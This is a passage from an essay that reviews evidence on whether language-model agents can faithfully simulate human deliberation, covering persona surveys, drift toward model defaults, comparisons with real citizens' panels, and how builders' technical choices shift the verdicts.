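The comparison so far is between a stand-in and one person whose course of thought is fixed, but real people's conclusions may depend on accidents. In the discussion of Christiano's 2012 post, one reader objected that the process could be chaotic, because so much depends on the surroundings that the person inside chooses at the start. The reader added that designing those surroundings might change the person's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. In the reader's example, the person starts by creating an attractive companion, things get worse from there, and the person can put off the moral question indefinitely. The reader allowed that the result might still be good enough.

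Whom people talk to and what they study can have the same effect, even when nobody neglects the task. Suppose two exact copies of Alice start with different topics, one with the treatment of animals and the other with economic growth. Each creates advisers who know about her topic, and the advisers suggest what to study next. Fifty years later, the two have read different books and trust different people, and each has good reasons for every step she took.

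If Alice's own conclusions vary in this way, a stand-in should reach each of them about as often as she would. A bias still matters when her deliberation is chaotic, and the chaos can make it worse. Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the scale, each round moves her at random by about 0.1 points, and any departure from the middle grows by 5% a round. She ends at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half. A stand-in with the same randomness and a push of 0.01 towards 10 each round ends at 10 about 74% of the time. The push is a tenth of the size of the random movements, so no single transcript would look odd.

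The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more general doubt. Some people who deny objective moral facts still describe ethics as an inquiry, whose truth is whatever the inquiry ends with. Carlsmith suspects that this is not a normal kind of inquiry, because too little constrains it. If surveyors get the height of a mountain wrong, the next team can still measure the mountain. If the right values simply are the ones that reflection ends with, no independent fact can correct mistaken reflection. Much of the reason to expect λ below 1 in science then does not apply to ethics.

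He also argues that idealized reflection may have no single end point, since the order of a person's reading and experiences can shape their values. In ordinary life, for example, someone might fall in love, move to a new city and pick up the opinions of new friends. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn them into an egoist. It is unclear whether ideal reflection should include reading the novel, since the altruist would call the change brainwashing beforehand but insight afterwards.

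For the same reason, participants' approval of their own deliberation is weak evidence. A process that gives Alice new values will usually leave her glad that she went through it, because it led her to pursue what she now cares about. Carlsmith thinks a person could even be brainwashed into seeing the brainwashing as enlightenment. So a simulated panel that has stopped changing its mind and endorses how it got there satisfies premise 1 but may still violate premise 2. To test for convergence, a builder would have to start several panels from different positions and see whether they reach the same one.

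Carlsmith allows that many different reflection procedures may give similar answers, and that some agreement may survive even if they do not. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would end up devoted to eating bricks. One person replied to his arguments that people can proceed in small steps, each approved by the previous stage, and that this would often be better than relying on their present judgement. But that person expected the simple version of this approach to lose its value after the first few steps, once people had fixed the most obvious problems. Asked how much reflective people would agree, Carlsmith called it an empirical question and guessed that individual deliberators would be fairly sensitive to where they start.

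### Measuring λ in people

Researchers could estimate λ for human deliberation without any stand-in by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving the groups different opening briefings, so that their average ratings start 2 points apart. Both groups would then get the same evidence and meet separately for ten rounds. They would end about 0.7 points apart if λ = 0.9, 2 points apart if λ = 1, and 3.3 points apart if λ = 1.05. With a typical spread of 2.5 points between individuals, about 60 independent participants in each group would usually be enough to tell these cases apart. People who talk to each other are not independent, so the researchers would need more participants, divided into many small panels within each group.

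Such an experiment should cover factual and moral questions separately, and should include small and large starting differences in case λ depends on their size. It would not measure β, which requires comparing a particular stand-in with people. A single panel would not be enough, however long it met, because one group's opinions can settle out of fatigue or politeness. The Korean reactor panel showed where one group of citizens ended up after three days, but not whether a group that started with different opinions would have reached the same view.

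For longer periods, the only evidence is historical. Mathematicians in different countries who start from the same axioms accept the same theorems, which suggests a λ well below 1 where proofs are available. Religious denominations that share a scripture have stayed divided for centuries, which suggests a λ of about 1 or more on some questions of value. But mathematicians read each other's papers, so some of their agreement may come from copying, and churches also split over money, politics and land. Historical communities also differ from a single person who thinks for a thousand years without ageing or dying, because new generations may correct mistakes that one mind would keep.

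Long deliberations also require a much more precise estimate of λ. If two groups start 2 points apart and hold one round a day for about fourteen years, or 5,000 rounds, the difference between them shrinks to about 0.01 points when λ is 0.999 but grows past the limits of the scale when λ is 1.001. After the first ten rounds, the difference would be 1.98 points in the first case and 2.02 in the second, and telling those apart would take about 60,000 people in each group.

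## Language models in place of people

Much of the appeal of using language models in place of people is that they can simulate 60,000 participants for each group in an experiment at modest cost, when recruiting that many people would be difficult. The results are informative about people only if the simulated participants give the answers that people would give and change them as people would. Researchers have tested both, first with simulated people who answer alone and then with simulated people who talk to each other.

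### Personas and surveys

In the usual method, described in *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a researcher has a model play many virtual people, gives each one a persona drawn from participants' profiles or past behaviour, and adds up the answers. A persona can be a single line, such as "a 52-year-old woman from Busan who finished high school", or several paragraphs of life story.

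In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that a model given demographic profiles could reproduce some of the overall results of real surveys. But in 2025, Wang and colleagues warned that models used in place of people can misrepresent identity groups and make their members seem more alike than they are.

Most of this research has used multiple-choice questions. Of 53 simulation studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, only 11 included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it. Researchers therefore know much more about which options simulated people pick than about whether they give the reasons real people would give. In a panel, reasons matter at least as much as choices, because members respond to each other's reasons.

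Jang and colleagues measured the flattening in recent models. They took 640 Korean personas from a public collection, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. They asked them eight questions from two national surveys, with two options per question. Most of the tests used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. For four of the questions, the table shows how the share of its answers choosing the first option changed as the researchers supplied more information about the person.

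| First option and its alternative | No persona | "A South Korean citizen" | Sex, age, education and region | Full life story | Real Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 68% |
| Climate adaptation before renewable energy | 1% | 19% | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| Renewable-energy technology before recycling technology | 100% | 100% | 76% | 12% | 51% |
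| Tax benefits for families before cash payments | 0% | 0% | 15% | 11% | 56% |
| Average gap from real people, all eight questions | 41 points | 39 points | 30 points | 31 points | |

Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose one option at least 99% of the time on six of the eight questions. Personas reduced the average gap from 41 points to about 30, and four demographic facts were enough to do this. Adding life stories did not reduce the gap further on average, perhaps because the stories don't describe real people and so contain no evidence of what anybody thinks. On climate policy, the model's answers were nearly uniform with or without personas, but personas moved it from almost never putting adaptation first to almost always doing so.

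With full personas, the six models the researchers tested were 23 to 31 points away from real Koreans on average. On each of the eight questions, a majority of real Koreans favoured the first option, in some cases narrowly, and each model's personas reversed two to four of those majorities. The gap hardly changed when the researchers allowed a neutral answer, sampled the answers with some randomness or used the original questionnaire. When GPT-6-sol played 256 Americans, the gap between its answers and Pew Research Center surveys was 33 points.

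The personas also failed to reproduce differences between groups. Whenever one group of real Koreans favoured an option more than another group did, the researchers checked whether the personas differed in the same direction. GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in the rest, which is no better than chance. For example, 32% of its personas aged 60 and over favoured tougher environmental penalties, the lowest share of any age group. Among real people of that age the share was 53%, slightly higher than among those aged 19 to 29. A simulated panel with the right proportions of old and young, or of graduates and non-graduates, may therefore still hold unrepresentative opinions.

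### Digital twins

Demographic labels don't describe any particular person, so an obvious remedy is to give the model more information about a real one. A *digital twin* is a model conditioned on data from a person or a population to reproduce what they might say or do. The agents that Park and colleagues built from in-depth interviews are the most encouraging example, but each answered a survey on its own rather than taking part in a discussion. There, a twin must also infer what the person would think about questions the interview may not have covered.

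Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this in *HABERMOLT*, using a public website and its users. An AI agent interviews each user, writes what it learns into a memory file, and then takes part in online deliberations for them. The agent can write an opinion from the memory file while the user is away, or the user can choose a particular deliberation and be interviewed on the topic before the agent joins.

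Agents' opinions were more alike when written from memory than when they followed an interview. The average similarity between pairs of opinions in the same deliberation, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all of the agents had a substantial memory file. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents. Agents with longer memory files wrote very slightly more similar opinions.

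This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users who complete an interview about a topic may differ from those who do not. Users of such a site may also agree with each other on many things. Still, the simplest explanation is that when the file contains nothing relevant, the agent writes what the model would have written for anybody, even if the file is long. The platform partly guards against this by emailing users about things their agents have done and letting them correct the opinions, a check that is not possible with the hypothetical people in a sealed deliberation.

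### Drift towards the model's default answer

A language model that starts with the opinion of the person it simulates may still change it during a discussion. For *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then had these characters debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's default position. Every participant privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round of turns. The researchers repeated each debate 40 times with different characters.

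The default participant hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. When the default was close to the Democratic position, as it was on three of the four topics, the Republicans gave up much of their view. When it was near the middle, both sides moved to the middle. Most of the change came in the first cycle. The partisans drifted in the same direction even when the researchers removed the default participant, so persuasion by that participant cannot explain the drift.

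The study also provides causal evidence, which is rare in this field. The researchers asked an agent with a partisan persona 100 political questions, collected 20 answers to each, and fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the resulting 2,000 examples. The training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. They then reran the debates with the original life stories. When the model had been trained on Republican answers, the simulated participants ended up less concerned about climate change and more concerned about illegal immigration, although their personas were unchanged. The underlying model therefore influences the outcome of a debate and can override the persona.

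Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found a similar drift with five other models. They had a separate model score what the participants said, in case the participants' self-ratings were misleading. Republican characters again moved towards the Democrats, while Democratic and neutral characters stayed roughly where they started.

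The two simulation studies disagree about what happens when allies talk to each other. Real people often become more extreme in like-minded groups, as Hobolt and colleagues found with Labour and Conservative supporters in England. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulations, however, two Republicans talking to each other became more moderate. Bandaru and colleagues saw like-minded characters reinforce each other on some topics, but tested this on only one model, Llama 3.2. Whether simulated allies radicalize each other may depend on the model, the topic or the way researchers measure attitudes. The drift of Republican characters is better supported, because it appeared in both studies and in several models.

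### What the other participants contribute

A drift towards the model's default raises the question of whether simulated discussion has any effect at all. Jang and colleagues tested this with six agents, three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read everything the others had said and then spoke for two to four sentences. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which side it was on. In a control, the *sealed monologue*, each agent spoke just as often but saw only its own earlier turns.

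Nearly half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides during the debates, and on six of seven questions a room that had started evenly divided ended with a clear majority. But the results were almost the same after sealed monologues, in which the agents talked only to themselves. On whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 agents out of six chose the environment after both debates and monologues. On tax benefits for families, the average was 0.05 out of six in both. The largest difference was on environmental penalties, the question that divided the personas most, with 2.5 agents in favour after a debate and 1.95 after a monologue. In five of the six models, the overall difference between debates and monologues was less than half an agent per room. It was larger in the sixth, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-flash, but still small.

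The comparison shows that a change of opinion in a simulated debate is not evidence of persuasion. It does not prove that the simulation is unfaithful, because people can also talk themselves into a new opinion, and nobody ran the same control with people. If 50 Koreans had spent three rounds writing down their thoughts alone, some would have changed their minds too.

Two further experiments make it harder to believe that the agents were weighing reasons. In one, the researchers added a line to the first prompt that told the agent which side it supported but gave no argument. Without the line, 40 to 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model. With it, between 0 and 27% did, and almost none of the GPT-6-sol agents did. The added line had a larger effect than the whole discussion.

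In the other experiment, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the label that gave the argument's source. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own previous turn, 75% with no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's and 18% when it was labeled as a fellow participant's. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was labeled as a fellow participant's than when it had no label. Part of this pattern could be realistic, since people may well trust an expert more than a stranger in the same room. But deliberation is meant to let people learn from each other, and a panel whose members discount what the others say is a poor model of it.

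Nothing in the transcripts would have alerted a reader to the problem. Rooms in which no agent ever changed its mind scored at least as high as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points.

### Comparisons with real assemblies

The 2017 reactor panel allowed a harder test, because the organizers surveyed the panel at several stages and published individual records from the first survey. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from these records, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. They chose the records so that the group matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. The agents answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and answered again. Then they debated for three rounds in groups of six. The figures are the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

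| | At the start | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

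In all six models, both the sealed monologues and the debates ended with a majority for halting construction. The real panel's first survey differed from its final figure by 2 points, while the simulations missed that final figure by 10 to 29 points. The real panel's percentages stayed steady even though many members made up their minds during the process, with 36% undecided at the start and only 3% at the end. Support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%.

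When two groups in the real panel, such as supporters of two parties, differed by more than 5 points at the start, the agents usually put them in the right order. Depending on the model, they got 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons right. This is far better than the chance-level result in the national surveys, possibly because these personas included a political party. But the agents misestimated each group's support by 10 to 32 points, so a builder could trust such a simulation to show which group favors the reactors more, though not how the vote would go.

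The researchers also checked whether the models already knew the panel's recommendation. Asked directly, all six correctly reported that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, but their agents still voted to halt it. When the plant was given a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away, GPT-6-luna by 26 points. If the real name was keeping those three closer to the real panel, testing on a well-known past deliberation makes a simulation look more accurate than it would be on a new question.

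This result is not conclusive. The real panel spent three days with experts, question sessions and moderators, while each agent read two summaries of a few hundred characters and spoke a few sentences in each of three rounds. The personas had only five attributes, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. All of these differences could matter. The real panel is also a single case. But a shortage of information does not obviously explain why the summaries made five of the six models less favourable to the reactors, when the real panel became slightly more favourable after its presentations and study materials.

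*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers many more topics, with 1,980 runs on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, among them Swiss health care and a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle. In each run, five agents answered a questionnaire. In two-thirds of the runs, they then discussed the topic for two rounds before answering again. In the rest, they answered twice without talking, as a control. The eleven setups used models from five developers, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

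The questionnaire asks participants to rate a few dozen statements about the topic (the *considerations*) and to rank a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, i and j, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are, as a correlation ρ(C), and how similar their rankings are, as a correlation ρ(P). The *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI), a measure from political science, is

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average over all pairs of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

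A group scores 1 if every pair agrees about the policies exactly as much as it agrees about the considerations. The index does not reward consensus, so two people who disagree sharply about both can still score high if their disagreement about the policies follows from their disagreement about the considerations. Suppose a pair's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.7 but their rankings of the policies correlate at only 0.1, perhaps because one of them has not noticed what a policy would do. Their DRI is −0.2. If a discussion clears this up and the correlation between their rankings rises to 0.6, their DRI rises to 0.8.

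People's DRI rose by about 0.099 during the 12 real assemblies. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029, and the range of plausible values for this gain just included zero. The agents' gain was largest on practical questions such as the bridge, and was negative on some disputed ones, including Swiss health care reform and begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. The agents did about as well as participants in a European deliberative poll on an automated score for respectful, well-argued discussion.

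Flechtner also measured how far apart the members of each group were, as the average distance between their complete sets of answers. Real people moved closer together during deliberation, from 18.8 to 17.6. The agents started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and moved slightly apart, to 6.8 or 6.9. Groups that mixed models from different developers started at about 9.5, half the human level.

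The agents in these runs started out alike, as expected given their identical instructions and lack of personas. A pilot study of 60 deliberations, on three topics with two models, tested a way to make them differ. An algorithm sorted each real assembly's members into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations, a model wrote a value profile for each cluster, and each of the five agents received one profile. The starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level. One cause is that every cluster got one seat regardless of size. On one topic the clusters had 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 members, so one participant's views had as much weight as those of 14 others.

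The extra diversity did not make the agents deliberate as people do. Their DRI fell by 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the real assemblies on the same topics, people's agreement rose more on the policies (by 0.104) than on the considerations (by 0.077). The agents' agreement rose on the considerations (by 0.066) but did not rise on the policies. Flechtner concludes that agents tend to adjust their reasons to fit their preferred policies. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which told each agent to keep to its viewpoint throughout, and the viewpoints included positions on policy. The pilot is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

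### Training a model to represent one person

The most favourable evidence comes from a study in which people contributed more. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) proposed judging a representative by the group's outcomes rather than by whether it says exactly what the person would have said. Judging by wording is stricter than necessary, since two people can raise the same objection in different words, and it may also be too lax, because small differences in wording can accumulate as others respond to them. Let ω be the group's final decision and Q(ω) the payoff that each member gets from it. The representatives are equivalent to the people if the expected value of Q(ω) is the same with either, for every decision procedure and every payoff function under consideration. This resembles Leike's preferred test of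 whether simulated panels reach the same decisions as real ones.

The experiment used records of 1,662 sessions in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom tried to agree on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator turned the opinions into a draft statement, each person critiqued it, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers fine-tuned two models, of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a person's critique from the question, the draft statement and the person's opinion. They tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data.

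When untrained models wrote the critiques, the members' estimated agreement with the final statement fell significantly, but it fell little or not at all when trained models wrote them, even when they wrote all of the group's critiques. The larger model's critiques also reflected individual concerns. One real participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, and the larger model's critique included the same worry. The smaller model's critique only praised the draft. A representative that praises every draft would bias the outcome towards the mediator's first draft.

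The model had to supply less in this test than in the others. Jang and colleagues' agents had to infer what a person thinks about a reactor from five facts about that person, while the representatives in the British study had the person's own written opinion on the same question and only had to predict a reaction to a paragraph. The participants never read each other's opinions or critiques, so they could not persuade one another, and the model could not get persuasion wrong. The mediator also tended to ignore critiques that differed from the rest, which hides errors when a model replaces only one person.

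The scoring was also indirect, because one model estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement and another judged how the new statements compared with the originals. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that real people should do the validation. The outcome test would treat two statements as equivalent if they gave each member the same payoff, even if they recommended different things. That is acceptable if the aim is a statement people can live with, but the test misses the error that matters when the aim is to find out what people would conclude.

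The study does show that fine-tuning on people's own words can make a model a much better stand-in for people in one step of a deliberation. Leike proposed this kind of training for simulating a whole deliberation. Nobody has yet trained models on recordings of people arguing with each other and then compared the verdicts of simulated and real panels on new questions.

### Which way the bias leans

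The most consistent bias in these studies is towards agreement. Simulated people from the same group answer alike, agents without personas start with a third as much diversity as humans, and groups that start evenly divided end with large majorities. The simulations therefore understate disagreement, whichever side the objectors are on.

The direction of the bias on a particular question is much less predictable. In the American debates, the default position was closer to the Democrats on three topics out of four. But models do not lean left on everything: all six in the Korean study preferred voluntary efforts to tougher penalties for protecting the environment, whereas 54% of real Koreans preferred penalties. On family policy, 2–11% of personas, depending on the model, favoured tax benefits over cash payments, compared with 56% of real people. Each error went in the same direction in all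 six models, so a builder who compared the models only with each other would have missed both.

On other questions the models give opposite answers. When asked whether to relax the income limits on housing loans or reserve more homes for newlyweds and families, 98 to 100% of the personas from the two GPT-6 models chose the loans, compared with 16 to 39% of those from the other four models. Real Koreans were almost evenly divided, with 53% choosing the loans. This is a verdict flip, because only the model changed while the question and the personas stayed the same.

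These results mean that the bias b in V = R + b + e has a different value, and often a different sign, for each combination of model, question and persona. A builder could not measure b on environmental questions and subtract it from answers about housing. The bias also need not point towards what the model would say without a persona, since a few lines of persona produced large shifts in GPT-6-sol's climate answers. In a debate, however, there is fairly strong evidence that agents move towards a position set by the model. In the Korean study, the end point was on the side that most of the personas had chosen in the survey, and in the American study, fine-tuning the model changed the end point.

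### From three rounds to a century

All of these simulated deliberations were short. If six agents each speak three times at 60 words a turn, they produce about a thousand words, which people would say in about seven minutes. The longest debates ran for about ten rounds. None of the experiments ran for thousands of rounds, so they do not show whether a bias of 15 points after three rounds would grow, shrink or stay the same over a simulated century.

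An experiment by Jang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of λ, the share of a difference that survives each round. The researchers filled some six-agent rooms entirely with supporters of one option and others entirely with its opponents, so the two kinds of room started six supporters apart. On whether to prioritize renewable-energy or recycling technology, GPT-4.1-mini's rooms ended only 1.3 supporters apart after three rounds, which gives a λ of about 0.6. GPT-6-luna's rooms on the same question ended 3.7 supporters apart, which gives a λ of about 0.85. On education and child care, GPT-6-luna's rooms ended with all six agents on the same side wherever they had started, although a room that matched real opinion would have had 3.5 agents on that side. Each figure comes from a handful of rooms, so these results are only indications.

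If these rates continued, the starting opinions would soon stop mattering. At a λ of 0.85, a difference of six agents would shrink to about 0.2 after twenty rounds. The hopeful argument requires this convergence, and a builder who started several simulated panels from different positions would see them reach the same view. But on five of the seven questions that the researchers tested most thoroughly with GPT-6-sol, real opinion lay outside the range where the rooms ended. The longer such a simulation runs, the less its verdict depends on the people it represents and the more on the model. In people, λ on questions of value may be close to 1, and if so their starting opinions would still matter long after those of the agents had stopped mattering.

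All of these studies compare agents with ordinary people, not with people after ideal reflection, so a defender of simulated deliberation could argue that the agents reflected better. Perhaps well-informed, patient Koreans would have halted the reactors, and the agents came closer to that judgment than the panel did. The comparison with the panel cannot rule this out. But some of the findings do not depend on any comparison with people. Better reflection does not explain why six models playing the same 498 people started between 29 and 89% in favour of the reactors, why the verdict on housing depends on which model the builder uses, or why an agent would abandon its view when an argument is labelled as its own last turn but keep it when the same argument comes from a colleague.

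Better models and training may well reduce these errors for deliberations that real people have held. The fine-tuning experiment on Mistral showed that training on 2,000 examples can move the end point of a debate, and the British study showed that training on real people's words makes a model represent people better. A builder with records of many real panels could use both methods to bring simulated verdicts closer to those of the panels. No such records exist for a century of idealized reflection, so a builder would have to decide where the debate should end before moving its end point.

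## How builders' assumptions enter through technical choices

A builder who decides where a debate should end is openly making a judgement about values. Most of the decisions behind a simulated deliberation look more like engineering, and a builder has to make at least seven of them before the verdict comes out:

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Which people | A random sample, a sample matched on age and education, or one seat for each viewpoint |
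| Which model | A brain emulation, a trained predictor, or one of many language models |
| How much detail | Four demographic facts, a life story, or the person's own stated opinion |
| How long | Three rounds, ten rounds, or a simulated century |
| How many runs | One, forty, or several thousand |
| When to stop | After a fixed time, when everyone agrees, or when people stop changing their minds |
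| What counts as a good match | The same winner, the same average opinion, or the same spread of opinions |

With three options for each choice, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to simulate the same deliberation. A builder usually reports one of them.

### Three sensible defaults

Giving each viewpoint one seat is a sensible way to ensure that a panel hears every argument, but it favours small groups when the panel votes. In one of Flechtner's simulations, five agents represented clusters of 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 real people. If the two large clusters supported a proposal and the three small ones opposed it, the real people would approve it by 24 votes to 5, but the simulated panel would reject it by 3 votes to 2. Allocating the five seats in proportion to cluster size would correct the vote, but the two large clusters would take all five, leaving nobody to raise the small clusters' objections.

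One choice about how much detail to include is whether to remind the simulated people of their own views. As the Korean experiments showed, adding one line that states an agent's position prevents most changes of side. Jang and colleagues also found that this line worked as well as having the agent argue for its position in an opening speech. Agents changed sides again when the researchers hid the agents' own earlier turns from them before asking for their opinions, but not when the researchers hid an ally's turns. Including the reminder is realistic, since real people remember their views, but it favours whichever side starts with more supporters. Leaving it out is also reasonable, since people deliberate in order to reconsider, but that favours the position towards which the model drifts.

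In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had language models play the jurors in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a defendant. Adding an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly and accept sound counter-arguments tripled the average number of changed votes with Meta's Llama-4-Scout, from 2 to 6 per run. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average was 1 with or without the instruction. Ersoz attributes the difference to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but this is a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways and each combination had only three runs. Still, the result suggests that builders can't predict the effect of an instruction to be open-minded from its wording.

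The rule for stopping also affects the verdict. Ersoz polled the jurors every twelve turns and ended a run when they were unanimous or when three polls in a row showed no change. Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended without a unanimous verdict. If a city used this rule and kept its existing policy whenever a panel failed to agree, the rule would favour that policy. By contrast, the tool for simulating large groups of people in *WhatIf* (2026) forces a group to settle on one destination when it takes too long to decide where to go. That makes sense for people heading for an exit, but in a moral deliberation the same rule would produce a verdict even when the participants were deadlocked.

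A stopping rule can favour agreement even if it doesn't force agents to agree. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three agents talked for up to ten rounds, and a group counted as agreed when all three declared the same answer in the same round. Suppose an undecided group has a 10% chance of agreeing in any given round and would often change its mind later. A builder who polls the group once, at the end, will find agreement 10% of the time, while one who stops at the first agreement will find it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

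Letting everyone speak may have a similar effect. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), the simulated participants almost never stayed silent, although the rules allowed it. The paper lists this as a possible reason they agreed more than people do.

### Who attends and how the meeting works

Some choices that look important may matter less than ones that look technical. In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) simulated public meetings about a bus network and varied who attended. Each meeting had eight participants from a pool of 64 personas. Some meetings had mostly affluent older people, some mostly car owners and some mostly low-income bus users. For up to eight rounds, a planning agent proposed routes, the participants criticized them and voted, and the agent revised the plan.

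Who attended the discussion made no statistically significant difference to the average cost or quality of the network, although a representative group tended to produce slightly fairer plans. Holding a discussion made a large difference on the smaller of two test networks. Without one, the program chose a published plan that served 99% of trips with no change of bus. After discussion, that share fell to 77 to 80%, and the operator's cost fell by more than half, even when most participants depended on buses.

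Cho and Wu conclude that a well-designed process can make up for unrepresentative attendance. Another possible explanation is that the bus users and the car owners wanted much the same things because the same model played every participant. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, and Cho and Wu present it as a sensitivity test, not a replica of real meetings.

They also defined an acceptable plan in advance. It needed an average vote of at least 0.55 out of 1, could leave no more than 20% of demand unserved, and could not affect different groups too unequally. With the same thresholds, 90 to 100% of runs produced an acceptable plan on the smaller network but only 20 to 50% did on the larger one. A builder who chose the thresholds on the smaller network would have unintentionally set a much stricter standard for the larger one.

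### How far the results can move

Researchers can measure the total effect of such choices when they have human answers for comparison. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, did this for simulated survey respondents, which social scientists call silicon samples. The first of two studies used data from 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One measures how strongly a person believes that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares the person's gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

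Cummins had language models predict each person's answers and varied four things:

- the model, from a list of nine;
- the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or the amount of reasoning for models with that setting instead;
- the information about each person, which was either nothing, age and gender, or a full demographic profile;
- the way of asking, with all eight questions in one prompt, one scale at a time, or one question at a time.

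Four of the models had two reasoning settings each and the other five had four temperatures each, which gives 28 combinations of model and setting. Three levels of information and three ways of asking bring the total to 252 *configurations*. Nearly all of them produced usable answers, and Cummins compared them with the real people in three ways.

| What Cummins compared | Human figure | Simulated samples |
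|---|---|---|
| Ranking of people on the just-world scale (1 is a perfect match) | | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking of people on the gut-feelings scale | | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distance from the real spread of just-world scores (0 is a perfect match) | 0.05 between two halves of the real sample | 0.19 on average |
| Distance from the real spread of gut-feelings scores | 0.03 between two halves of the real sample | 0.07 on average |
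| Correlation between the two scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

A researcher studying whether belief in a just world is related to racial preference could therefore have found a strong positive link, no link or a negative one, depending on small changes to the configuration. The most accurate configuration, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with full profiles and one question at a time, gave a correlation of 0.24. With only the temperature changed, the correlation was −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

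No configuration was best on all three comparisons, because they test different abilities. For example, adding three points to everybody's score leaves the ranking perfect but makes the distribution of scores inaccurate. Success on one comparison was a poor predictor of success on another, and the configurations that ranked people best on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at estimating the link between the scales. Matching the distribution of scores on one scale did not predict matching it on the other.

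Part of the error comes from the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people in half, one half typically missed the other half's correlation by 0.24, and the simulated samples did nearly as well, missing it by 0.26. However, the configuration that most often beat the human half had no information about the people it was meant to simulate, and the seven best had at most their age and gender. These configurations came close to the human correlation without representing particular people. Random variation between model calls is not the main cause of the differences between configurations, since correlations still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among those with the temperature at zero.

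The second study reanalysed Argyle and colleagues (2023), a paper that had been cited more than 1,300 times. Argyle and colleagues gave a model all but one of an American survey respondent's answers and had it predict the missing one. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers, such as church attendance and party, was associated among the real respondents and in the predictions. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72, which suggested that the model had captured how Americans' attitudes fit together.

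Cummins repeated the procedure with 500 of the respondents and 66 configurations, varying the model, temperature or reasoning, prompt style and amount of information. Thirteen configurations did not produce enough usable answers because some models refused to predict a person's race, gender or age. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Leaving out race, gender and age made all 66 usable and widened the range to 0.01 to 0.86. The original result was better than most of the alternatives, and a different reasonable setup could have led the same researchers to a much more pessimistic conclusion.

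Good settings also did not carry over between the studies. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the reanalysis, but in the first study it was worse than about three-quarters of the configurations at estimating the link between the two scales. Newer models were not consistently better either.

Cummins chose the best configuration using half of the people and tested it on the other half. In the reanalysis this worked fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the second. In the first study, the chosen configuration matched the link between the scales almost exactly in one half (0.169 against 0.165) but missed it badly in the other (−0.02 against 0.357). The small sample probably explains much of this failure.

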